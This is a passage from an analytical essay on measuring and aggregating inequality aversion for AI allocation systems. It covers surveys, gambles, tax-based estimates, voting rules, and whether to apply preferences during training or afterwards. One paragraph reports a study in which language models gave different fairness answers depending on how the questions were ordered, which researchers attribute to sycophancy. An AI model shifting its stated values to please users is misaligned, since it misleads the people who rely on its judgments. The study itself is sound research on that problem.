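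A variant assumes that the government takes an equal amount of wellbeing from every taxpayer. For someone who pays a share t of their income in tax and a share m of the next pound they earn, this gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-t)}$$

If the tax system is assumed to demand an equal sacrifice from everyone, an average tax rate of 20 per cent and a marginal rate of 30 per cent imply an inequality aversion (ε) of 1.6. A flat tax always implies exactly 1, even if the country adopted it without considering inequality. The premise that sacrifices should be equal is also ethical, so this estimate doesn't avoid moral argument.

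### Asking about life satisfaction directly

Layard and Oparina asked people to value gains in life satisfaction, without using gambles or taxes. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,068 adults, representative of the UK by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the country had answered. They then judged how valuable it is to help someone improve by one point, depending on where that person starts. Layard and Oparina fixed the value of moving a person from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

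| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The median value falls from 83 for the step that starts at 3 to 49 for the step that starts at 9, where the level is three times as high. Under a power mean, 3^ε is therefore 83/49, or about 1.69, and ε is 0.48. Layard and Oparina got the same figure from a regression on all the individual answers, with a standard error of 0.013. With these weights, moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is worth more than moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9.

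The small standard error covers only sampling error. Including the fixed first step lowers the estimate to 0.39, and fitting the average answer instead of the median raises it to 0.62. The estimate also depends on which point on the scale counts as zero wellbeing. If that point is 2, roughly where people in an earlier British study placed death, the same median values give an ε of about 0.3.

The 21 per cent of respondents who said that the questions made no sense at all had an ε of −0.10, compared with 0.61 for the 27 per cent who said that they made complete sense. Similarly, ε was −0.09 among those who found the task very difficult and 0.51 among those who found it very easy. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina suggest that 0.48 may understate how much the public minds inequality.

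That is probably right, but a convinced utilitarian would also give every step the same value, so the numbers alone can't show whether a respondent was convinced or confused. Dropping the confused respondents wouldn't be neutral either, because education was the main predictor of finding the questions clear, and people with less schooling would have less say in the resulting value.

Views also differed between groups. The estimate was 0.55 for people under 35 and 0.36 for those over 54. It was 0.53 for people who rated their own lives at 7 and 0.14 for those who rated them at 10. None of the groups reached 0.85, where the choice in the running example switches from policy A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), to policy B, with outcomes (6, 6, 5).

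### Asking through gambles

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) got a very different answer in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They asked 300 British adults to rate five imaginary lives, ranging from one with a job the person loves and a close family to one of illness, debt and loneliness. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

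Each participant then faced two kinds of gamble. In a medical version, they chose between a life they were certain to have and a treatment that could leave them better or worse off. In a policy version, they chose between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in themselves. The chance of the bad result started at one in two and fell in stages, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

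Excluding gambles that involved death, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79 per cent to risk in their own lives. Neither tendency was clearly linked to left-wing or right-wing views.

Layard and Oparina compared the two surveys. If moving someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 counts as just over 50 in their own results and between 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' answers. On a power mean, the figure of 2 corresponds to an ε of about 3.5, and the figure of 13 to an ε of about 1.8.

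A single ε probably does not describe the gambles. In each policy gamble between two-point steps, the median participant treated the loss as about six times as important as the gain. With a fixed ε, a power mean implies that this ratio shrinks as lives get better, so keeping it at six requires an ε of about 3 near the bottom of the scale and about 7 near the top.

Another difficulty is that people tend to treat a tiny chance as if it were much larger. The median answers to the policy gambles imply that the actual spread of life satisfaction in the UK, which averages 7.45, is only as good as everyone having 5.69. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for a typical degree of overweighting, the largest such gap fell from 1.76 points to 0.74, and with an extreme correction it fell to 0.36. The corrected figures are extrapolations, because the researchers found no studies that had measured the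 effect for chances below one in a hundred.

Whether to make the correction at all is partly a moral question. A policymaker should remove the caution if it is a mistake and respect it if it is a considered preference. Cooper and colleagues warn that it would be bold to claim that a statistical model gives a better account of what voters want than the voters do.

### Opposite answers from the same people

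Different samples can't explain the whole disagreement. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) put two questions about income to a random sample of Finnish adults. One was about taxing people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, with part of the money lost in the transfer. The other was a choice between two wage distributions, one close to Finland's own and one with a 10 per cent higher average but wider gaps. The researchers set the figures so that a person with a particular ε would be indifferent, and each respondent saw the figures for one value of ε.

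| ε used to set the figures | Amount reaching the poor from each €100 | In favour of the transfer | Preferred the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | 71.7% |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | 58.2% |

More people opposed the transfer than supported it even when half the money arrived, which puts the median ε below 0.5. But most people preferred the more equal wages even at the last setting, which puts the median above 3. Of the 505 respondents who opposed the transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair pay but not unconditional payments to those who aren't working.

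The transfer question may hardly have measured ε. When the amount reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50, support fell by only six percentage points. Most respondents seem to have judged the idea of the transfer and paid little attention to how much the poor would receive.

Other research shows the same split. Del Campo and colleagues collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. Those based on whole income distributions or tax systems were usually above 1, with most between 1 and 2, while those based on transfers between particular people or countries were usually below 1. They think the estimates differ because people dislike imposing a loss on someone they can identify. *The atlas of inequality aversion*, which estimates ε for a broad range of countries, quotes an earlier judgement that there is "little consensus" on how to estimate it for income.

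This disagreement is large enough to reverse a decision. The last column below treats the outcomes of policies A and B as life satisfaction in the first two rows and as income in the rest.

| Method | Outcome | Typical ε | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one-point gains | Life satisfaction | 0.48 | A |
| Gambles | Life satisfaction | About 1.8 to 3.5 | B |
| Transfers between people | Income | 0.1 to 0.5 | A |
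| Comparing whole societies | Income | 1 to over 3 | B |
| Existing taxes | Income | Mostly 1 to 2 | B |

An engineer who wanted either policy could find a respectable survey to support it, without even confusing income with wellbeing.

### Choosing each question from the last answer

A better questioning procedure could remove some of the noise. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues adapt binary search in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (2026), so that each answer rules out part of the remaining range. With the questions suggested for an assembly, someone who picks policy B over policy A and then (9, 9, 3) over (6, 6, 5) has an ε between 0.85 and 1.7.

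The method measures precision by how much the parameter can change a score, because very high values all have almost the same effect. Doubling the precision takes about one more question. In the experiments, the search needed ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

Becquey and colleagues tried the search on four language models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4. In a disaster relief scenario, every model came out roughly utilitarian when the search started from the utilitarian end, but the models tended to come out more egalitarian when it started from the other end. The researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to want, and propose asking some random questions first. A simple check would be to run the search from both ends. If the results differ, the model (or the person) has no stable value.

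One careless answer can also make an ordinary binary search permanently rule out the correct half of the range, so an organiser working with people would need to repeat some questions.

The parameter in this work is not ε, and no formula converts one into the other. Becquey and colleagues score losses instead of benefits, with

$$\left(\sum_i w_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1$$

where sᵢ is the loss to group i and wᵢ is that group's known weight. The utilitarian rule is p = 1, and higher values give more weight to the largest loss. Substituting p = 2 into the usual p = 1 − ε would give ε = −1, which favours the better-off, when p = 2 in fact protects the people who lose most.

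Adjusting the sign doesn't solve the problem, because the ε that matches a given p depends on where people are on the scale. Suppose a loss is the distance from 10 on a ten-point scale. People at 9 and 8 then have losses of 1 and 2, so at p = 2 the person at 8 counts twice as much as the person at 9. An ε of 5.9 would give the same ratio. People at 2 and 1 have losses of 8 and 9, and matching their ratio at p = 2 would take an ε of only 0.17. A developer who elicits p over losses therefore has to train the system on losses too.

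### Why a measured value may not be a fair one

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think. Layard and Oparina accept this, calling the right degree of egalitarianism "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer" and offering their estimate as evidence for political decisions.

Critics of elicited values also object that attitudes to risk are not moral views about other people. Someone who gambles with their own life bears the loss and has agreed to the odds, whereas an allocation system imposes the loss on someone who may not have agreed to them. Results from the gambles support this distinction, since 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. However, people who were cautious about one tended to be cautious about the other.

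Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, found a similar difference with a simpler task. Participants saw how much two hotel guests would enjoy each of four drinks and chose one drink for both. In one example, the drink that was best for the less satisfied guest gave the two guests enjoyment of 5 and 8, while the drink with the highest total gave 4 and 11. The first drink has the higher power mean only if ε is above about 1.5. Participants' choices mostly fitted the maximin rule, whether a person or a robot was serving. When the instructions told participants that they were one of the guests, but not which one, their choices moved towards the highest total. Each version had only about 35 participants, but the result suggests that giving people a personal stake changes what the question measures.

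Taxes are even weaker evidence, because they reflect political power and bargaining. Del Campo and colleagues call it "heroic" to assume that existing policies show what people believe is right, and point out that copying the ε implied by bad policies perpetuates those policies. They still think the estimates are useful where policies come from a democratic process, or where a government wants to treat inequality consistently across departments.

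Foreign aid shows how far wrong inferring ε from policy can go. Reports that 89 to 94 per cent of several countries' education aid to Zambia was lost on the way imply an ε between 0.52 and 0.74, but only if the donors knew about the losses and accepted them. If the figures are right, the donors apply a lower ε to foreigners than their tax systems imply for fellow citizens, which is hard to defend if all people count equally.

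People's answers may also reflect something other than ε. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a review of surveys and laboratory experiments, reports that a large fraction of participants reject the Pigou–Dalton principle, which every positive ε satisfies. Participants also care a great deal about why some people have more than others. A power mean does not account for these reasons, so it gives the same priority to a mother who stopped listening because her husband took the phone as to one who stopped because she already knew what was in the messages.

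### Why moral argument seldom gives a number

Someone who rejects measurement still has to put a number into the system. Moral principles can exclude some values of the parameter, as Del Campo and colleagues show for income.

| Principle | ε it requires |
|---|---|
| A transfer from a richer to a poorer person that leaves their order unchanged is an improvement | Above 0 |
| If less of a transfer is lost on the way, both sides should end up better off | Above 1 |
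| Taking a percentage of a rich person's income is an improvement if a poor person's income rises by the same percentage | Above 2, or at least 1 in a weaker form |
| Everyone should have the same | Infinite |

None of the principles that stop short of full equality sets an upper limit on ε, and the stronger ones are as controversial as the value they are meant to justify. Suppose a rich person has 100 and a poor person has 10. If we take 10 per cent from the rich person to add 10 per cent to the poor person, the rich person loses 10 and the poor person gains 1. Many people would want to know what ε this implies (just over 1) before accepting the principle. Climate economists have mostly settled on ε = 1, and Del Campo and colleagues found that they rarely gave much justification for it.

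A developer could instead work out what each value implies and reject the ones that seem wrong. If one mother served by ARMMAN has listened for twenty weeks and another for two, an extra week for the second counts about 3 times as much as one for the first at ε = 0.48, 10 times as much at ε = 1 and 100 times as much at ε = 2. A thoughtful person might find 100 excessive and 3 too little, but would have trouble saying why the answer should be 10 and not 15. This method also relies on the same kind of judgment that survey respondents make, but from only one person.

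The best reply that defenders of measurement have is that philosophers test principles against their own judgements about cases, and it isn't obvious why those judgements should count for more than the public's. Doubts about the evidence apply in both directions, though. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, Bognar (2012) questioned whether survey findings about health care supported a philosophical argument against giving priority to the worse off that had started from them.

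### Surveys for the limits, argument for the choice

One compromise is to take the limits from surveys and use moral argument to choose a value between them. For life satisfaction, the two British surveys would give a range from about 0.5 to 3.5.

That range settles two of the four questions suggested for an assembly. Everyone whose value falls within it would choose (9, 9, 4) over (6, 6, 5), since that preference changes at 3.7, and (9, 9, 9) over (12, 12, 4), since that preference changes at 0.36. The range does not settle the other two questions, where the preference changes at 0.85 and 1.7. One of these is the choice between policies A and B.

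Moral argument is needed earlier than the compromise suggests, because somebody must decide which surveys count. An allocation rule applies to strangers who haven't agreed to a gamble, which is a good reason to leave out questions about people's own risks. Existing taxes can also be left out, since they are weak evidence of what anyone thinks is fair. That leaves questions about how an impartial decision-maker should treat other people, but the answers to these still disagree. Direct ratings of life satisfaction support policy A, while the choices about hotel drinks suggest a much higher ε.

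Asking which mistake would be worse doesn't help to choose ε within the limits, because the answer depends on the same trade-off that ε expresses. Wrongly picking A leaves one person with 2 instead of 5, while wrongly picking B leaves two people with 3 points less each. The choice needs another basis, such as the purpose of the programme. If donors fund a health service to reach women whom other services miss, its managers have a reason to choose from the upper part of the range.

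More careful surveys could probably narrow the limits. An organiser could show respondents that their answers to two questions imply different values, as the Finnish answers did, explain the effects of each value, and let them revise their answers. If most people then moved towards one value, that result would deserve more weight than either of the original two. None of the surveys described here did this.

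There is also a risk in letting surveys set firm limits. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that policies giving priority to the worse off won't necessarily have majority support. A public that cared little about those furthest behind would set an upper limit too low to protect them, and they would be a small minority of any representative sample. A developer could reasonably go outside the limits in such a case, but should then have to explain why. (Combining the answers of people who disagree is a problem of its own.)

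A developer should publish its value of ε and say whether it rests on measurement or ethical judgment. If a developer sets ε at 0.48 because that is the British median, a better survey could refute that factual claim. The survey would not refute a moral judgment that a value of 1 is fair.

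## How to combine people's different values into one

Even a perfect survey would give a developer many values of ε, but the developer has to set a single value in the system. Layard and Oparina's British figure of 0.48 for life satisfaction is a median, and other ways of combining the same answers give different numbers.

A group can either have each member name a value of ε and let the system choose a policy using the median, or vote directly on the policies. The two methods give the same result for policies A and B, but they can give opposite results for other policies.

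### Voting on ε and voting on outcomes

The usual argument for choosing the median value is the median-voter theorem. It assumes that each person has a favourite value and that their support falls steadily on either side of it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of income tax, where a politician whose ideal rate is 20 per cent would hardly prefer 70 per cent to 40. If someone proposes a value below the median favourite, the person at the median and everyone with a higher favourite will prefer the median, as will that person and everyone with a lower favourite if the proposal is above it. Each group is a majority, so no other value can beat the median.

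That condition is reasonable for a tax rate, but it can fail for ε because people mostly care about ε for the policy it selects.

Suppose that three judges, with ε of 0, 1 and 3, must choose a policy for three other people. Option X gives those people (3, 3, 30) and option Y gives them (2, 12, 14). The judges' power-mean scores are:

| Option | Judge with ε = 0 | Judge with ε = 1 | Judge with ε = 3 |
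|---|---|---|---|
| X (3, 3, 30) | 12 | 6.46 | 3.67 |
| Y (2, 12, 14) | 9.33 | 6.95 | 3.38 |

The first and third judges both prefer X, for opposite reasons. The first prefers it because its total is 36, against 28 for Y, and the third because the worst-off person gets 3 instead of 2. The second judge prefers Y, which raises the middle person from 3 to 12. X therefore wins a vote on outcomes by two to one. If the judges vote on ε instead, the median is 1, which selects Y. The mean, 1.33, also selects Y.

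The theorem doesn't apply because the third judge would rather the system used 0 than 1, even though 1 is closer to the judge's own value. The judge prefers 0 because settings of 0 and 3 both select X, while a setting of 1 selects Y.

X ranks above Y when ε is below about 0.72 or above about 2.44, and Y ranks above X in between. Policies A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), and B, with outcomes (6, 6, 5), switch order only once: A ranks higher when ε is below about 0.85, and B ranks higher above that. The judges' median ε is above 0.85 exactly when a majority of them choose a value above 0.85, so using the median to rank A and B must give the same result as a majority vote between them.

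A quick way to find an upper limit on the number of flips is to list the outcomes of both policies together from lowest to highest, leaving out any they share, and count how often the list switches from one policy to the other. The ranking can flip at most one time fewer than the number of switches. For A and B, the order is A, B, B, B, A, A, which has two switches, so the ranking can flip at most once. For X and Y, the order is Y, X, X, Y, Y, X, which has three switches, so the ranking can flip at most twice.

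This follows from Laguerre's theorem, which *A rule of signs for real exponential polynomials* restates. The theorem limits how many times a sum of exponentials can equal zero, and the difference between two policies' totals of u^(1−ε) is such a sum. One of the zeros it allows is always at ε = 1, where every u^(1−ε) equals 1, and that zero does not by itself change the ranking. With thousands of recipients, the limit would be too high to help, and a developer would have to compare the policies at many values of ε.

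This check is worth doing for a portfolio, the short list of tested policies a developer can offer. If the ranking of each pair on the list flips at most once as ε rises, and the number of voters is odd, then the ranking of the voter with the median ε matches the majority's verdict on every pair. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* calls this the representative voter theorem. The organiser can then ask voters about either ε or the policies.

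If some pair of policies flips twice, voting on the policies seems the obvious solution. People who have no ε to report can also take part. Someone who wants a floor of three weeks of messages for every mother can vote for X.

But a vote on policies may have no winner. Add option Z, which gives the three people (4, 8, 9). The judges score it at 7, 6.60 and 5.76, so their rankings are:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
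|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | X | Y | Z |
| ε = 1 | Y | Z | X |
| ε = 3 | Z | X | Y |

A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. If the judges vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins. The chair can therefore choose the policy by setting the order of the votes. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found similar cycles when people disagree only about how heavily to discount the future.

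Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, proposes using maximal lotteries for language models, and they would also work here. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the drawn option more often than it lost. If one option wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always picks it. With X, Y and Z, each option gets a one-in-three chance. This is fair to the judges, but ARMMAN might find it hard to explain to a mother that she lost her calls because a theory of fairness was chosen at random.

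### Averaging the values or the scores

Taking the mean of everyone's ε gives each person some influence, but the result depends on how people express their views. Suppose one mother has listened for two weeks and another for twenty. The three judges would value an extra week for the first mother at 1, 10 and 1,000 times an extra week for the second. The mean of those ratios is 337, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.5 and selects X over Y, whereas the mean of the judges' ε values selected Y. The median judge gives the same answer in either form, since a ratio of 10 corresponds to ε = 1. The mean also becomes infinite if even one judge believes in maximin, which corresponds to an infinite ε.

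The median has a different weakness, which is that a small change in opinion can move it a long way when people are polarised. If 51 people hold ε = 0 and 50 hold ε = 3, the median is 0. If one person switches from 0 to 3, the median jumps to 3, while the mean moves only from 1.49 to 1.51. The median of a small sample from a divided public could easily be the value held by the minority.

Averaging the judges' scores for each policy, instead of their values of ε, takes account of how much each judge thinks is at stake. It requires a common scale for the scores, and ε does not supply one. The power mean is one possibility. Another is the additive form behind governments' distributional weights, which averages u^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln u at ε = 1, over the recipients. For any one judge the two scales always rank policies identically. Combined across the three judges, they disagree about A and B:

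| Judge | A, power mean | B, power mean | A, additive | B, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 6.67 | 5.67 |
| ε = 1 | 5.45 | 5.65 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| ε = 3 | 3.30 | 5.60 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Average | 5.14 | 5.64 | 2.77 | 2.46 |

B wins on the power mean scale and A wins on the additive scale. The additive scale shrinks the third judge's strong objection to A to a difference of 0.03, so the utilitarian judge decides almost alone. The additive result also depends on the unit. If the outcomes are in weeks and the developer measures them in blocks of ten weeks instead, the third judge's difference grows a hundredfold, the utilitarian's falls to a tenth, and B wins. The power mean avoids this particular problem because a change of unit multiplies every judge's score by the same factor, but it is still only one of the possible scales.

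Economists have studied a similar problem, the choice of a discount rate. In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) imagine a series of committees that each decide how much of a public asset to spend now. The members disagree about how much less the future should count. If each committee maximises a weighted sum of its members' scores, later committees keep departing from earlier committees' plans. Suppose a committee gives equal weight to two members, one who discounts at 1 per cent a year and one who discounts at 6 per cent. In today's plan, the patient member's view of spending thirty years from now carries about 4.5 times the weight of the other's. When that year comes, a new committee weights the two members equally again and spends more than the old one planned.

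If each committee votes instead on how much to spend now, the result is the plan the median member would have chosen. Millner and Heal show that a majority prefers this plan to the one averaging produces, whatever the weights. With the discount rates that economists recommended in a survey, voting often did better even by the averaging committee's own measure. This is a good argument for the median, but it requires members to vote on a single number and to have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member likes a number less the further it moves in either direction from their favorite. X and Y show that preferences over ε may not be single-peaked.

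### Treating ε as uncertain

A developer could also treat people's answers as evidence about a correct value that nobody knows. It would give each value of ε a probability and choose the policy with the highest expected moral value. The economist Martin Weitzman took a similar approach to discount rates, treating experts' opinions as uncertain estimates of one true rate.

The arithmetic is the same as for averaging scores, with probabilities in place of people, so the same problem of scale arises. Suppose the three judges' values are equally likely. If the developer takes as the unit a week for the mother who has listened for twenty weeks, then a week for the mother who has listened for two is worth 337 units on average. If the unit is instead a week for the mother who has listened for two weeks, then a week for the other mother is worth 1, 0.1 or 0.001 units, an average of 0.367, and the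 first mother's week counts only 2.7 times as much as hers. The ratio of 337 corresponds to an ε of 2.5, which selects policy B, and the ratio of 2.7 corresponds to an ε of 0.44, which selects policy A.

Millner and Heal report the objection that people's opinions about discount rates mix ethical views with forecasts of economic growth. People's answers about weeks of listening would also mix ethics and fact. Research could settle the factual part, and it makes sense to assign probabilities to its possible answers. Doing the same for the ethical part makes sense only if there is a correct degree of inequality aversion, which many of those people would deny.

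Another rule, minimax regret, needs no probabilities. For each policy, it finds the judge who loses most compared with their own favourite, then selects the policy for which this largest loss is smallest. On the power-mean scale, the largest losses under X, Y and Z are 2.1, 2.7 and 5, so the rule selects X. Manski's *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) recommends considering this rule for combining people's preferences. He and two colleagues had earlier used it to choose a climate policy when economists' discount rates ranged from 1 to 7 per cent.

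Manski also explains the rule's main drawback. When a population has only two views, the rule gives the same answer whether one person in a thousand holds the second view or half do. If anyone may propose a value for ε, it gives a great deal of power to whoever holds the most extreme one.

Maximising the lowest score that any judge gives has the same fault to a greater degree. A power mean falls as ε rises, so the judge with the highest ε always gives the lowest score and alone determines the outcome.

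### A system trained to win votes

An early AI experiment trained a system on votes, without an inequality-aversion parameter. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an online investment game for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent. A redistribution rule then divided the fund among them.

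The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted in pilot games. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each rule's chance of being played again equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

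| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the trained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 776 | 66% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution, plus growth | 740 | 61% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

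The winning rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with less, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Its lead over the third rival disappeared in the most unequal games, where it got 47 per cent.

The experiment showed that a system can learn a popular rule without anyone specifying a welfare function. It is weaker evidence about fairness to strangers, because the players voted on their own earnings. Koster and colleagues found that payouts relative to starting coins best predicted the votes, and built their simulated voters to vote on that basis.

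They also warn that majorities may neglect minorities. The game gave minorities some protection, because a neglected player could stop contributing. The rule trained on self-interested players favoured the three poorer ones so heavily that the richer player did stop, and everyone lost. Mothers neglected by ARMMAN's system lack this protection because they have no contribution to withhold.

Later work relies less on the researchers' own ideas. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts from a random rule, collects votes, trains a better rule and repeats. After about seven cycles, it beat strong rules that people had designed.

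In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to maximise players' total return, rather than votes, in a game where people could keep what they received or return some of it with interest. This target amounts to ε = 0, yet the players ended up with roughly equal gains. A simpler rule based on the planner's policy performed about as well and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this research to simulated networks of overlapping local pools. Where recipients can give something back, ε may matter less than for a programme that only hands out help.

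### Exaggerated answers

If people know how their answers will be combined, some will change them to get the outcome they want. Suppose three people prefer ε values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the system uses the mean. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 0.5 and the system selects policy A. If the third person prefers policy B and reports 10 instead of 1, the mean rises to 3.5 and the system selects B. The median would still be 0.5, so a system that used it would select A.

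In *One vote, one value* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton made an early case for using the median in group decisions. *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

The median resists exaggeration because a person above it can only move it by reporting a value below it, which pushes the result further from what they want. This argument assumes that each person's preferences have a single peak, and the choice between X and Y shows how it fails when they don't. The judge with ε = 3, who cares most about the worst-off, wants X, but the median of the honest reports is 1, which selects Y. If this judge reports 0, claiming not to care about inequality at all, the median becomes 0 and the system selects X. The utilitarian judge could also get X by reporting 3. If both judges misreport, the median stays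 at 1 and the system selects Y.

Where views do have a single peak, the organiser can use rules other than the plain median. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes a result that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. If a rule treats all voters alike, never chooses a value when everyone would prefer another, and gives nobody a reason to lie, then it takes the median of the n reported values and n − 1 fixed values, which count as extra votes.

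An organiser could use the fixed values to set a default. If all of them are 1, the result stays at 1 unless every real voter wants a higher value or all want a lower one. Spreading them evenly over a permitted range brings the result close to the mean while still resisting exaggeration. Placing half of them at each end of the range gives the ordinary median when the number of voters is odd.

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that when a system learns a rule from people's behaviour, participants who know this may try to influence the rule, and nothing in the training process prevents them. For example, a patient who expects an allocation system to learn from her answers has a reason to give answers that would help patients like her.

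### Choosing the rule that combines

Someone has to choose among these methods, and whoever does can decide who gets 30 weeks of messages and who gets 3. When X, Y and Z are all available, the median ε gives Y, the mean gives Z, and the average of the power-mean scores gives X.

A natural way to choose a rule for combining people's values is to ask them which they prefer. Manski criticises economists for choosing the rule themselves while claiming to respect individual preferences, and suggests studying what people think about it. But he recognises that people will disagree about the rule too, so a planner would need a "second-order welfare function" to combine their views, and presumably a third to justify the second.

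A vote on the method might achieve little, as the three judges show. If they can work out what each method would select, the first wants to average the scores, the second wants the median and the third wants the mean, so their votes form the same cycle as before.

One way to stop the regress is to find a rule that a group would select when using that same rule to choose between methods. In Millner and Heal's committees, majority voting is such a rule, at least when the only alternative is averaging, because a majority always prefers voting to averaging. The circle among X, Y and Z shows that a group choosing ε can't rely on having such a rule. A more practical remedy is to settle the method before anyone knows which policies will be considered, so that people have to judge it on general grounds such as resistance to exaggeration. Manski doubts that a society would agree on a method even then.

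Often, though, the choice of method will make no difference. For policies A and B, the same three judges' values lead to B under majority vote, the median, the mean, averaged power-mean scores and minimising the largest loss. Only the additive scores, measured in single weeks, lead to A. A developer can easily run this comparison for every list of policies it offers and publish which methods give different results.

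## Whether it is better to decide in training or afterwards

Once a group has agreed on a value of ε, a developer can train the system on it or apply it later to what the system has learned. The economist Joshua Gans gives a general argument for applying preferences later in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. His theorems concern predictions and the weights people put on errors or objectives. Extending them to ε is an inference that works better for some systems than for others.

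### How training can lose information

In Gans's simplest example, a person chooses between two actions without knowing which of two things is true. Suppose a health worker must decide whether to call a mother who may be about to stop listening. A needless call costs 1 and failing to call a mother who then stops costs 3. If q is the probability that she will stop, not calling costs 3q on average and calling costs 1 − q, so the worker should call when q is at least a quarter. In general, the threshold is

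$$\tau=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a missed case.

The developer could instead build these costs into training by counting errors on mothers who stop three times as heavily. The system would then report an inflated score,

$$s(q)=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)}$$

which reaches one half exactly when q reaches a quarter. Calling everyone with a score of at least one half produces the same list as before, so if learning were free, the two methods would tie.

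But data and computing power are limited, and developers penalise complicated models to stop them from memorising noise. A system learns to tell two kinds of mother apart only if doing so reduces its training loss enough, and weighting the errors changes the size of that reduction.

Suppose that a system trained only for accuracy sorts the mothers into two equal groups, with a 5 per cent and a 35 per cent chance of stopping. The worker calls the second group, and the average cost is 0.40 per mother. Now suppose that weighted training makes the system sort them less well, into groups with chances of 16 and 24 per cent. Both are below the threshold of a quarter, so the worker calls nobody and the average cost is 0.60. Changing the threshold afterwards cannot bring the cost back to 0.40, because the system no longer separates the mothers well enough.

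### When the result holds

Gans proves that building in preferences loses information in this way under two main conditions. One is the diminishing-value condition. Let H₀(q) be the lowest average loss a system can achieve at belief q under plain training, and H₁(q) the lowest under training with preferences. The condition is that H₁(q) − H₀(q) is convex (curves upwards). This means that building in preferences reduces the reward for telling cases apart, and reduces it most for the systems that do this best.

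The other condition is that one of the two trained systems is more informative overall. This could fail if one were better at spotting mothers who will almost certainly stop and the other at spotting those who almost certainly won't.

If both conditions hold, plain training gives predictions at least as informative as those from training with preferences. Better information cannot make a person worse off on average if they use it well, because they could always ignore it. Training without preferences and applying them afterwards is therefore at least as good for every decision that maximises expected utility, including decisions that nobody had in mind during training.

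The diminishing-value condition is easy to break. For the usual weighted loss, it holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and ⅓ satisfy it and weights of 3 and 1 do not, although both pairs weight one error three times as heavily as the other. The larger pair triples the training loss, which makes every distinction more worth the resources needed to learn it. Gans accepts that building in preferences can then produce a more informative system.

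The experiments still mostly favour deciding afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained systems to classify chest X-rays and photographs, usually with one class weighted 99 times as heavily as any other. For pneumonia, training without the weights and applying them afterwards gave a weighted loss 7 per cent lower than training with them. Applying them afterwards also gave a lower loss in the six other comparisons, by 1.4 to 27 per cent. The final classifications improved less, and their score rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other three chest conditions.

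The strongest evidence on the other side concerns models that are too simple to describe the world correctly. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting a model and then optimising with fitting the model directly to make good decisions. The direct method does better when the form of the model is wrong, but the two-step method can do better when the form is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) also finds that the direct method does better when the model's error is large relative to the noise in the data. SAHELI simplifies a mother's week to engaged or not engaged, so its developers would have to test both methods.

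### Language models trained on one weighting

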